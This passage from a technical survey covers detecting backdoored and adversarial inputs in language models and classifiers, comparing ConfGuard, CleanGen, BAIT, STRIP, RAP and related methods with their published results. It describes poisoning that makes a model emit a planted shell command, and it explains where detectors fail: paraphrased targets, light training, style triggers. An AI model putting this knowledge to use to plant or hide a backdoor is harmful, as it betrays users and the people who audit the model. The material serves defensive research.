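A required answer format can cause the same problem in any model. If an application requires answers in JSON, a data format that typically starts with a curly bracket, the first token is a bracket for both benign and attacked prompts. The detector should start reading at the first position where more than one token is plausible. The builder can find this position by plotting the entropy at each position for a sample of ordinary answers.

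## Catching backdoored answers that are abnormally certain

SPD and FJD examine the start of an answer, where a jailbreak often makes the model less confident than usual. A backdoor that makes the model output a fixed text tends to have the opposite effect. When the trigger appears, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to each token of the planted text. A detector that flags only low confidence would miss this answer, so the defender has to look for very high confidence that lasts for many tokens.

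### Why the model is so certain of a planted answer

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to lower the average NLL of the answers in its training data. Each time the model sees an answer, the adjustment makes that answer's tokens a little more probable. An attacker who wants a fixed answer, called the target, attaches the same text to every poisoned example, so the model sees it far more often than any ordinary answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, calculate how often:

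$$F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is the number of passes through them, and $\lambda$ is the poisoned share. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poisoned, the model sees the target 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite research by Carlini and colleagues in which a model was very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data.

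Ordinary answers contain what Wang and colleagues call branch points, where several continuations are plausible. After "I don't have any", for example, the model might write "idea", "opinion" or "information". A planted target has no branch points, because the model was trained on only one continuation. Wang and colleagues call the resulting run of near-certain tokens a sequence lock.

This argument applies to any kind of trigger, even a common word, such as a politician's name, that ordinary users type without knowing what it sets off. A perplexity filter is unlikely to flag such a word, but the planted answer should be equally certain whichever trigger produced it.

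### Counting consecutive certain tokens

ConfGuard, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, needs only the top-1 probability at each token of the answer:

1. Set a counter to zero when the answer begins.
2. If the top-1 probability of the next token is above 0.99, add one to the counter. Otherwise, reset it to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, stop the answer and report a backdoor.
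4. If the answer ends first, treat it as normal. In the tests, answers could have at most 50 tokens.

Suppose the model is certain of nine tokens, gives the tenth a probability of 0.97 and is then certain of nine more. Although 18 of the 19 tokens pass, the counter never exceeds nine, so there is no alarm. The conference version by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) differs in raising the alarm as soon as the counter reaches 10.

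Changing the run length required for an alarm by one token can matter. Suppose each token in a benign answer had a 70% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that 11 given tokens in a row all pass would then be $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%. But a 50-token answer has 40 places where such a run could start, so the chance of at least one is about 23%. If ten tokens in a row were enough for an alarm, the chance would be about 33%.

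Near-certain tokens come in stretches, so they aren't independent. After the first half of a proverb, a model assigns probabilities near 1 to the tokens of the second half, but much lower probabilities to the words that might start the next sentence. Long runs of near-certain tokens are therefore more common in formulaic answers than the calculation predicts, and rarer in free-flowing ones. Measuring the longest run in each of a large sample of benign answers gives a better threshold than deriving one from the overall share of near-certain tokens.

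Raising either the probability threshold or the required run length lowers both the TPR and the FPR. Wang and colleagues suggest a probability threshold between 0.98 and 0.995. The best run length was about 14 on two of their datasets and about 9 on the third. A long run length can miss short planted texts, because a text with fewer tokens than the run length triggers the alarm only if the model is also certain about the tokens around it.

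The builder should compute the probabilities before applying any sampling temperature. A split of 0.95 to 0.05 between two tokens becomes 0.997 to 0.003 at a temperature of 0.5, so an uncertain token would exceed the threshold. A service that displays text as the model writes it should also delay the display by at least ten tokens. Otherwise the user will see most of a short planted answer before the alarm.

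### Comparing each token with a second model

A model can be certain for good reasons, such as grammar or a well-known phrase, and top-1 probability doesn't reveal the reason. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, therefore compare each token's probability with the probability that a second model, the reference, gives to the same token. Their suspicion score is the ratio

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

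If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. The table gives three invented cases.

| Token | Model in use | Reference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word of a common phrase | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | Keep |
| Fact that the reference knows less well | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | Keep |
| Part of a planted answer | 0.98 | 0.001 | 980 | Replace |

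Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can replace a token only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. The two models can therefore differ considerably in harmless ways without triggering a replacement. On benign prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens.

The reference can be a weaker model, but it must divide text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 2,000 public examples. To save time, the model in use writes four tokens before the reference checks them all in one run. If the reference rejects one, CleanGen also discards the tokens after it. Generating a token this way took 1.3 times as long as without CleanGen. The figure rose to 1.85 times when the reference checked every token separately, and to 1.93 times when it checked 20 at once, because more tokens were discarded.

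Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors:

| Planted behaviour | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% |
| An extra line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotion of a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful answers, after several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, in a single turn | 77% | 3% |

Several of these behaviours have no fixed wording, so the ratio can be informative even when the answer contains no long run of tokens that the model predicts with high certainty. On a ten-point test of answer quality, the backdoored models' scores fell by at most 0.04 points.

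The method depends on the reference model not having the same backdoor. Li and colleagues found that it still worked when the reference had a different backdoor, with attacks succeeding at most 5% of the time. A greater risk is that both models were trained on the same poisoned public data. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen stopped three backdoors planted with 1% poisoned data, including one that had succeeded 90% of the time, but limits this finding to defenders with a trusted reference model suited to the task.

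CleanGen repairs answers instead of flagging them, and the number of tokens it replaces is not a reliable sign of a backdoored answer. For the backdoor that adds a line of code, CleanGen replaced fewer tokens in triggered answers than in benign ones, because the planted line was only a small part of the program.

### ConfGuard, perplexity, ONION and CleanGen on the same backdoors

Wang and colleagues compared four detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. They planted backdoors with five kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. Every backdoor had the same target output, a shell command that downloads and runs a script. The datasets included SIQA and CommonsenseQA, which contain multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday knowledge, and UltraChat, which contains conversations.

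Wang and colleagues adapted ONION and CleanGen to detect whole inputs, which neither method was built to do. ONION flagged an input if deleting suspicious words from the prompt changed the answer from malicious to benign. CleanGen flagged one if its repaired answer differed too much in meaning from the original answer. The perplexity baseline flagged a text if its perplexity under GPT-2 was more than three standard deviations above the mean of a clean dataset.

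The table gives the TPR and FPR averaged over the five triggers, and the time per input on SIQA with a rare-word trigger. Without any defence, an input took 5.42 seconds.

| Detector | SIQA, TPR / FPR | UltraChat, TPR / FPR | CommonsenseQA, TPR / FPR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 5.44 s |
| Perplexity | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% | 7.33 s |
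| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 10.94 s |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 13.12 s |

ConfGuard has by far the best results and adds almost no time or memory, since it only counts probabilities that the model has already computed. It beats ONION most clearly on triggers that have no odd word to delete. With the sentence-structure trigger, ONION caught between 1% and 7% of attacks, depending on the dataset, while ConfGuard caught at least 98.6%. With the three styles, ONION caught between 2% and 20%, and ConfGuard at least 93%.

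The perplexity baseline could probably do better. In any set of values, at most 10% can lie three or more standard deviations above the set's mean, so an FPR of 53% means that the benign test texts differed greatly from the clean data used to set the threshold. A threshold set on texts similar to the benign test texts would have raised far fewer false alarms, though it would presumably have caught fewer attacks too.

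CleanGen also looks worse here than in its intended use. Its 54% FPR on CommonsenseQA means the repaired answer often differed from the original on harmless questions. Wang and colleagues suspect the two models' probabilities were too far apart on this dataset. The running time is long because this test needs both the original answer and the repaired one. Subtracting the 5.42 seconds for the original leaves 7.70 seconds, 1.42 times the normal time, which is within the range Li and colleagues measured.

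ConfGuard's low false positive rate on SIQA is weak evidence that the rate would stay low on longer answers. Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer the multiple-choice questions with a short sentence, "The answer is" followed by the option. An answer in this form will usually end before it can contain 11 high-probability tokens.

The 5.3% false-alarm rate on UltraChat is more informative, but those answers were at most 50 tokens long. If each stretch of 50 tokens independently had a 5.3% chance of a false alarm, a 500-token answer would have a 42% chance. The true figure may be lower because false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of answer, but a service with long answers should still expect a rate well above 5.3%.

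On CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard's FPR ranged from 0.1% with the sentence-structure trigger to 22% with the Shakespearean one. Part of this spread may be due to chance. With rare-word triggers, the FPRs of ConfGuard, ONION and CleanGen were 13.79%, 6.89% and 51.72%, which match 4, 2 and 15 false alarms among only 29 benign answers. The average gives a group this small the same weight as a large one.

The false positive rate also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B with CommonsenseQA, it averaged 18.6%, and it reached 60% with a different target and rare-word triggers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was trained on these questions or similar ones, which made it unusually certain of its answers. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model also had a high rate, 47%, in one SIQA test. Anyone deploying ConfGuard should measure the false positive rate again for each model, especially after fine-tuning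 on a narrow task.

Wang and colleagues also tried a perplexity score on the answer itself, which uses the same window but flags the answer if the product of the token probabilities exceeds $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. Nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.93 have a product of 0.92, so this rule would flag them, while ConfGuard would reset its counter. The perplexity rule caught about as many attacks but had higher average false positive rates, at 5.2%, 11.3% and 12.1% on the three datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that consistent certainty is the more distinctive sign. However, if every token in a window exceeds 0.99, the product must exceed $0.99^{10}$, so the perplexity rule flags every window that ConfGuard flags, as well as others. The comparison would have been fairer if they had tightened the perplexity rule until both methods had the same false positive rate.

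### Scanning a model for a planted answer

ConfGuard can find a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a way to check a model before anyone uses it. Earlier scanners for text classifiers searched each possible class for a trigger that would produce it, which works when there are few classes. A language model can produce practically any text, so a scanner would have to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown answer at the same time.

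BAIT searches only for the answer. A model that has seen the same target many times learns which of its tokens follow which, and not just that the trigger leads to the target. Given the target's first token, the model therefore tends to write the rest even without the trigger. The scan proceeds as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and make it the first token of the answer to every prompt.
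3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the token with the highest average to every answer.
4. Repeat step 3 up to a length of 20 tokens. The mean of the chosen tokens' average probabilities is the sequence's Q-score.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and keep the sequence with the highest Q-score. If it is above 0.9, report the model as backdoored.

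Averaging next-token probabilities over prompts separates a planted answer from ordinary fluent text. Suppose a model has to start its answer with "Click" whether the prompt is a question about national parks, a request for a recipe or a request for news. A normal model will continue each answer differently, so no next token has a high average probability. A model with a planted advertisement continues all three the same way, so the advertisement's tokens have a high average probability.

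With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one test, the target was a kidnapper's message that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the simple procedure chose the wrong word and missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore looks one step further when the entropy of the averaged distribution is between 0.5 and 1. After "We are", the most likely next word had a probability of only 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". If the entropy is above 1, BAIT abandons the sequence, which saves a lot of time.

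Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the average probability of each further target token. For one Llama 3 model with 1% of its training data poisoned, the bound was 0.78. The derivation treats the trigger as having a 1% chance of being in any prompt, although the model receives the full prompt, which either contains the trigger or doesn't. They acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound, so the main support for BAIT comes from its test results.

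BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on open models, compared with about 0.6 for five methods that searched for a trigger and a target together. It also identified backdoors in three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, although the service returned only the 20 most probable tokens. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but scanning Gemma-7B took 40, mainly because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. BAIT scans each model only once, whereas ConfGuard and CleanGen have to check every answer.

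### Answers without a fixed wording

ConfGuard's high TPRs apply to a kind of attack that favours the detector. The planted answer was always one of three fixed strings: the shell command, a sentence recommending a website, or a line of HTML. An input counted as an attack only if the answer contained the whole string, so an answer that carried out the attacker's aim with different wording would not have counted as a missed attack.

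The argument from repetition doesn't apply when the poisoned answers vary in wording. If 1,000 poisoned examples have 1,000 different harmful answers, three training passes show the model each answer three times, as often as a clean one. The model may still learn to be harmful after the trigger, but it has no single text to memorise. ConfGuard would probably also miss the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, because random output should have high entropy instead of long runs of certainty.

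Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on a Llama 2 model in which the same propaganda message appeared in 10 or 20 paraphrased versions:

| Poisoned share of training data | Versions of the message | Triggered answers with the message | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 |

BAIT missed both models with 10% poisoned data because their Q-scores were below 0.9. Shen and colleagues consider these two less harmful because the attack often failed, but a backdoor that works half the time would still be a serious problem. With twice as much poisoned data, the links between tokens became strong enough to detect. Shen and colleagues also tried training a model specifically to weaken these links. BAIT missed the backdoor once they had altered 40% of the training data, and by then the model's score on clean prompts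 had fallen by a third.

The one indirect test of ConfGuard on answers without a fixed wording is in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), which examines backdoors that stay dormant until someone merges the model with others by combining their weights. Once active, they make the model give unsafe answers. An adapted version of ConfGuard had an F1 of zero on the dormant models, which is expected because a dormant backdoor doesn't affect the answers. Its F1 on the merged models was above 0.78, which suggests that some signal remains without a fixed wording, perhaps because unsafe answers often begin with similar phrases. However, flagging every input in a balanced test set would give an F1 of 0.67.

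Comparing two models is more promising for varied answers, as the CleanGen results suggested. *SpecGuard* (2026) measures how far a model's output departs from the predictions of a clean draft model, a smaller model that some services already run to speed up generation. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for backdoors that produced a long phishing message, false security advice or normal-looking code that skips a security check. It was much lower for a backdoor that promoted a brand in conversations about technology without set wording. A clean model might have mentioned the brand too, so the two models' predictions differed little.

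### Lightly trained backdoors

A backdoor can work even when the model isn't nearly certain of each token. Suppose the model gives each of a target's 15 tokens a probability of 0.95. If it always chooses the most probable token, it will write the complete target every time, yet ConfGuard's counter will stay at zero. If it samples tokens at random instead, it will still write the complete target 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$).

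ConfGuard's detection rate was lowest on CommonsenseQA, which fits this explanation. Going by the dataset sizes and the number of passes, the model saw the target about 10,000 times with SIQA, 4,000 times with UltraChat and 1,950 times with CommonsenseQA. The detection rate there came close to 100% only when Wang and colleagues poisoned 15% of the data instead of 10%. Even 1,950 repetitions is many more than the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, although their backdoors were of a different kind.

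Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, studied the effect of training intensity. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers at three intensities, which differed in learning rate and number of training passes. The lightest also used a different share of poisoned data. The researchers then tested three detectors that examine a whole model. Two searched for a trigger, and the third looked for unusual statistics in the model's weights.

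Light and heavy training each made the backdoor harder to detect than the usual moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight-based method's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests overstate how robust these detectors are, because most test backdoors come from a narrow range of training settings.

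Their results don't carry over directly to ConfGuard, which checks a generated answer instead of searching for a trigger. Light training should make the model less confident in the target and the target harder for ConfGuard to catch. Heavy training should make the model more confident in the target, but might also raise its confidence on clean answers and cause more false alarms. A useful test would plant the same target at several training intensities and record the attack's success and the longest run of high-confidence tokens. The most dangerous settings are those where the attack works but the runs are still short.

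### Harmless text that the model knows by heart

A detector can also wrongly flag a harmless answer when the model recites a well-known text. A software licence, a prayer or a national anthem may appear thousands of times in the pretraining data, just as a planted target does in fine-tuning, so a user who asks for the text of a common licence may get long runs of near-certain tokens. Copying can have the same effect. If a user asks the model to correct one spelling mistake in a paragraph, nearly every token of the answer is predictable from the prompt.

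Wang and colleagues checked whether memorised training data caused false alarms. They ran ConfGuard on 2,000 examples from each fine-tuning set and found average false positive rates between 0.6% and 9%, similar to those on new examples. But the model had seen each example at most five times, so the result doesn't apply to a licence it has seen thousands of times. A builder should test such texts separately, along with code templates and requests to quote or edit a passage.

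A reference model could settle many of these cases. When ConfGuard raises an alarm, the service could run a second model once over the prompt and the flagged tokens, and calculate CleanGen's ratio for each token. The second model should give a well-known licence almost the same probability, so the ratios will be close to 1 and the answer can continue. A planted command should have very high ratios, at least near its beginning. Most answers would take no longer, because the second model would run only after an alarm. This check can't catch attacks that ConfGuard misses, and it may wrongly confirm an alarm on an obscure text that the service's larger main model has memorised but the second model hasn't.

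## Disturbing the input and measuring how a classifier's prediction moves

A harmless answer can be as certain as a planted one, so a single confidence value needs something to compare it with. A defender without a clean second model can alter the input and run the same model again. This is easiest with a classifier:

1. Record the class probabilities $p(x)$ for the input $x$.
2. Make an altered copy $x'$, for example by blurring an image or deleting a word.
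3. Record the class probabilities $p(x')$.
4. Score the difference between the two, and compare the score with a threshold set on benign inputs.

Whether a large or a small difference is suspicious depends on the attack.

### Fragile adversarial inputs and stable triggers

An attacker who changes a photograph's pixels until the label flips has fitted that change to one photograph and one model. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) examined the area around such images and found, in one test, that an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the data. Most random directions from the adversarial image led back towards the original class, so it sat in a narrow cone surrounded by that class. Random noise therefore tends to undo part of the attack.

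On average, adversarial images were slightly further from the nearest class boundary than unaltered images (0.37 compared with 0.27), so they were not just borderline cases. They differ from unaltered images in that noise moves their logits consistently towards the original class.

By contrast, changing the rest of a text hardly affects the prediction as long as a backdoor trigger remains, because the attacker has trained the model to predict a chosen class whenever the trigger appears. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, put the trigger "cf" into texts for a backdoored classifier of Amazon reviews. With the trigger added, the classifier assigned the attacker's class to 99.8% of ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and 99.6% of strings of random words.

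The strength of the alteration therefore has to suit the attack:

| Input | Prediction after a mild alteration | Prediction after a strong alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Stays | Moves |
| Adversarial | Moves | Moves |
| With a backdoor trigger | Stays | Stays |

To find adversarial inputs, the defender alters each input mildly and flags it if the prediction moves a lot. Finding triggers takes a strong alteration, and the defender flags inputs whose prediction barely moves. Neither test can replace the other, since a mild alteration barely moves the prediction on a triggered input, just as on a benign one. The trigger test also assumes that the trigger survives the alteration. If the alteration happens to remove it, the prediction moves and the input isn't flagged.

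### Simplifying an image or adding noise to it

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, which appeared at a security conference in 2018, compared the prediction on an image with the prediction on simplified copies. One kind of simplification reduces the number of colour levels, and another smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities:

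$$s(x, x') = \sum_{c} |p_c(x) - p_c(x')|$$

The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. This is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier gives an attacked photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.05 for "cat", 0.93 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox". Smoothing the photograph changes them to 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. The score is 0.80 + 0.81 + 0.01, or 1.62. An ordinary photograph whose probabilities change from 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04 scores 0.08.

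Reducing the colour levels removes small changes spread over many pixels but not large changes to a few pixels, which smoothing removes. Xu and colleagues therefore made several altered copies of each image and used the highest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of legitimate training images exceeded it, which requires no examples of attacks.

The best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They caught 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, which both contain colour photographs. These figures are averages over up to eleven attacks, and the rates for some attacks were much lower. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of attacks by the fast gradient sign method, an early technique that changes every pixel by the same amount.

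The thresholds also differed greatly, from 0.003 on MNIST to 1.14 on CIFAR-10. Simplifying the images barely affected the MNIST classifier, but smoothing lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it must have changed the predicted label of at least one benign image in twenty. A detector should use alterations that barely change predictions on benign inputs, because otherwise the threshold has to be too high to catch moderate shifts.

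Roth and colleagues added random noise instead and measured how the gaps between logits changed. Let $y$ be the predicted class, $z$ another class and $l$ a logit. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the gap $d_{y,z}(x) = l_z(x) - l_y(x)$, which is negative because $y$ is the favourite.
2. Add random noise $\eta$ to several copies, and compute the average change in the gap:

$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[d_{y,z}(x+\eta) - d_{y,z}(x)\right]$$

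3. Standardise this change with the mean $\mu_{y,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$ measured on clean training images for the same pair of classes:

$$\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) = \frac{g_{y,z}(x) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}$$

4. Flag the image if $\bar{g}_{y,z}(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for any class $z$.

Suppose an adversarial image of a cat has a logit of 9 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", so the gap (cat minus dog) is −3. With noise, the logits average 7 and 6.5, and the gap narrows to −0.5, a change of 2.5. If noise normally changes this gap by an average of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised change is (2.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4. The predicted label is still "dog", so a detector that only checked for a new label would miss the attack. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of the original class, but usually not enough to make it the most probable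 class.

The standardisation matters because some pairs of classes are easily confused. Noise may often shift a clean image of a dog towards "cat" but hardly ever towards "lorry", so a shift towards "lorry" is much more suspicious than an equal shift towards "cat". The class with the largest excess over its threshold is also a good guess at the original label. Roth and colleagues trained an additional classifier on these scores, which raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

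The main experiments used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the test detected 94% to 99% of these images, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet classifiers, it detected at least 99.6%, with false positive rates of at most 1.9%.

For comparison, Roth and colleagues cite a detection rate of 55% for feature squeezing against PGD on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate just under 5%. But feature squeezing caught every example of Carlini and Wagner's attack, while the noise test caught 92%. These figures come from different classifiers and attack settings, so they don't establish which detector is better overall. They also come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later attacks designed against the noise test exposed flaws in it.

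### Removing each word from a text

Random noise doesn't carry over directly to text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) instead remove one word at a time and measure how the classifier's output changes. ONION also removes one word at a time, but it measures the perplexity of the remaining text.

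Their score is called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). Let $y^*$ be the predicted class for the complete text $x$, and $x \setminus x_i$ the text with word $x_i$ replaced by a marker for an unknown word. Then

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = l_{y^*}(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{y \neq y^*} l_y(x \setminus x_i)$$

A positive value means that the prediction survives without the word. A negative value means that removing this one word changes the label.

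In an example from Mosca and colleagues, a review calls a film "absolutely the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", which changed the predicted class from negative to positive. When the detector removes "tough", the positive logit is −1.50 and the negative logit is 2.14, so the WDR is −1.50 − 2.14, or −3.64.

| Word removed | WDR, original review | WDR, attacked review |
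|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Even removing "worst" from the original review leaves the label unchanged, because other words express the same opinion. In the attacked review, removing either replacement word reverses the prediction. Harmless words also matter more in the attacked review, where removing "absolutely" lowers the score by more than three points but hardly affects the original.

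The detector sorts the scores by size, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and gives it to XGBoost, another classifier built from many small decision trees. Sorting discards the words and their positions, so XGBoost learns only from the pattern of scores. Mosca and colleagues found that the first three scores influenced its decision most, which fits attacks that replace two or three words.

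Their baseline was frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS). In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes and colleagues observed that attackers tend to replace common words with rarer ones. FGWS replaces every word below a frequency threshold with its most frequent synonym, then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls. If an attacker has changed "good" to "commendable", FGWS may change it back.

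Mosca and colleagues trained the WDR detector on 3,000 texts, half of them attacked. The texts were IMDb film reviews, the classifier was DistilBERT, and the attacks came from a program called PWWS. They then changed one part of the setting at a time without retraining the detector:

| Test | Attacks caught, WDR | Attacks caught, FGWS | F1, WDR | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting as in training | 94.2% | 82.7% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
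| New classifier: LSTM | 86.8% | 69.6% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| New classifier: CNN | 90.0% | 79.6% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| New attack: TextFooler | 97.3% | 77.6% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| New attack: BAE | 96.3% | 50.2% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| New data: news articles | 96.1% | 84.6% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| New data: short film reviews | 85.1% | 67.8% | 0.74 | 0.79 |

WDR's largest lead over FGWS in the table is on BAE, which uses a language model to pick replacement words that suit the context. These words need not be rare, so FGWS has less to correct. WDR had a higher F1 than FGWS in 22 of the 28 tests and a lower F1 in five.

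WDR's lead in F1 is probably smaller than it looks. Mosca and colleagues' results at other thresholds show that WDR's F1 is an average over attacked and benign texts. The FGWS scores seem to cover attacked texts only, since otherwise the false positive rate on the same film reviews would have to vary implausibly between attacks. The FGWS score for BAE would be about 0.72 instead of 0.66 if it were calculated the same way as WDR's, still well below WDR's 0.88.

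WDR also raises more false alarms than FGWS. In the training setting it flagged about 10% of benign reviews, while the FGWS values imply 2% to 4%. Some of WDR's higher detection rate therefore comes from a threshold that flags inputs more readily.

WDR's results imply a false positive rate of roughly one in three on short reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only one or two words that determine its label. Removing "dull" from "a dull film" changes the prediction whether or not anyone has attacked the text. A builder should measure false positives separately for short inputs or exclude them from the test.

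WDR transferred between attacks much better than SPD did between GCG and AutoDAN, but all the attacks here replace a few words with others of similar meaning. The detector has learned to recognise when a label depends on very few words, and an attack that spreads its influence over a whole paragraph might not produce that pattern.

### Finding backdoor triggers with STRIP and RAP

A defender can detect triggers by disturbing the input strongly and looking for predictions that don't change. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this for images by superimposing other pictures on copies of the input. Copies of a cat photograph, each blended with a different picture such as a lorry or a ship, should produce uncertain or varied predictions. If the photograph contains a trigger, the classifier keeps predicting the attacker's class.

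STRIP averages the entropy of the predictions over $N$ altered copies $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ and flags the input if the average is low:

$$\bar{H}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_c(x^{(n)}) \log p_c(x^{(n)})$$

Suppose a classifier gives three disturbed copies of a benign input probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 for the first of two classes. Their average entropy is 0.54 nats. With a trigger in the input, the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, and the average entropy would be 0.10 nats.

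Averaging the entropies can hide disagreement between copies. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on one copy and "dog" 0.99 on the next, both entropies are low even though the label has changed. Taking the entropy of the averaged probabilities avoids this. In this example, that entropy is 0.69, while the average of the two entropies is 0.06.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images and needs only the model's outputs. For text, it replaces some of the words in each copy of the input. This can remove the trigger, a problem that blending images largely avoids. If STRIP replaces 40% of the words, a one-word trigger disappears from about 40% of the copies, and their predictions look normal. Replacing fewer words preserves the trigger in more copies but also makes benign predictions more stable.

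Yang and colleagues avoid replacing anything. Their method, RAP (robustness-aware perturbations), inserts one specially prepared word and measures the fall in probability:

1. Choose a class to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word $\hat{t}$, such as "mb".
2. Take clean texts of the protected class $y_T$, and measure how much inserting the word lowers the probability of that class:

$$\Delta(x) = p_{y_T}(x) - p_{y_T}(x + \hat{t})$$

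3. Adjust the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until $\Delta$ lies between a lower limit $c_{\text{low}}$ and an upper limit $c_{\text{up}}$ for most texts. The loss to minimise is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - \Delta(x)) + \max(0,\; \Delta(x) - c_{\text{up}})\right]$$

4. Set a threshold that only a tolerable share of clean texts falls below, such as 1%.
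5. When the model assigns a new text to the protected class, insert the word at the beginning and run the model again. If $\Delta$ is below the threshold, flag the text.

If a clean email's probability falls from 0.97 to 0.80, $\Delta$ is 0.17. The probability for an email with a trigger might fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.05, RAP flags only the email with the trigger, because its drop is below the threshold. The upper limit on $\Delta$ keeps the rare word from becoming so disruptive that it also overrides the trigger's effect. RAP changes only that word's embedding, so the model behaves the same on texts that don't contain it. However, the defender needs access to the model's weights, which STRIP doesn't require.

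Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP and ONION on the same backdoored classifiers. The Twitter and Jigsaw sets contain offensive and inoffensive posts. The table shows the share of attacks that each method stopped when the threshold allowed 1% false positives on clean validation texts:

| Data and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, rare word | 96.1% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
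| IMDb, sentence | 72.2% | 0.8% | 98.7% |
| Twitter, rare word | 89.3% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Twitter, sentence | 70.2% | 6.4% | 99.97% |
| Jigsaw, rare word | 27.2% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Jigsaw, sentence | 17.2% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

ONION almost never stopped a sentence trigger, and it did worse on offensive posts than on film reviews. Insults are often rare words, so ONION deleted them together with the trigger. The rest of the post was then inoffensive, so the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted. RAP avoids this problem because it leaves the original words in place.

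RAP also stopped at least 91% of the attacks that survived when users fine-tuned backdoored models on their own clean data.

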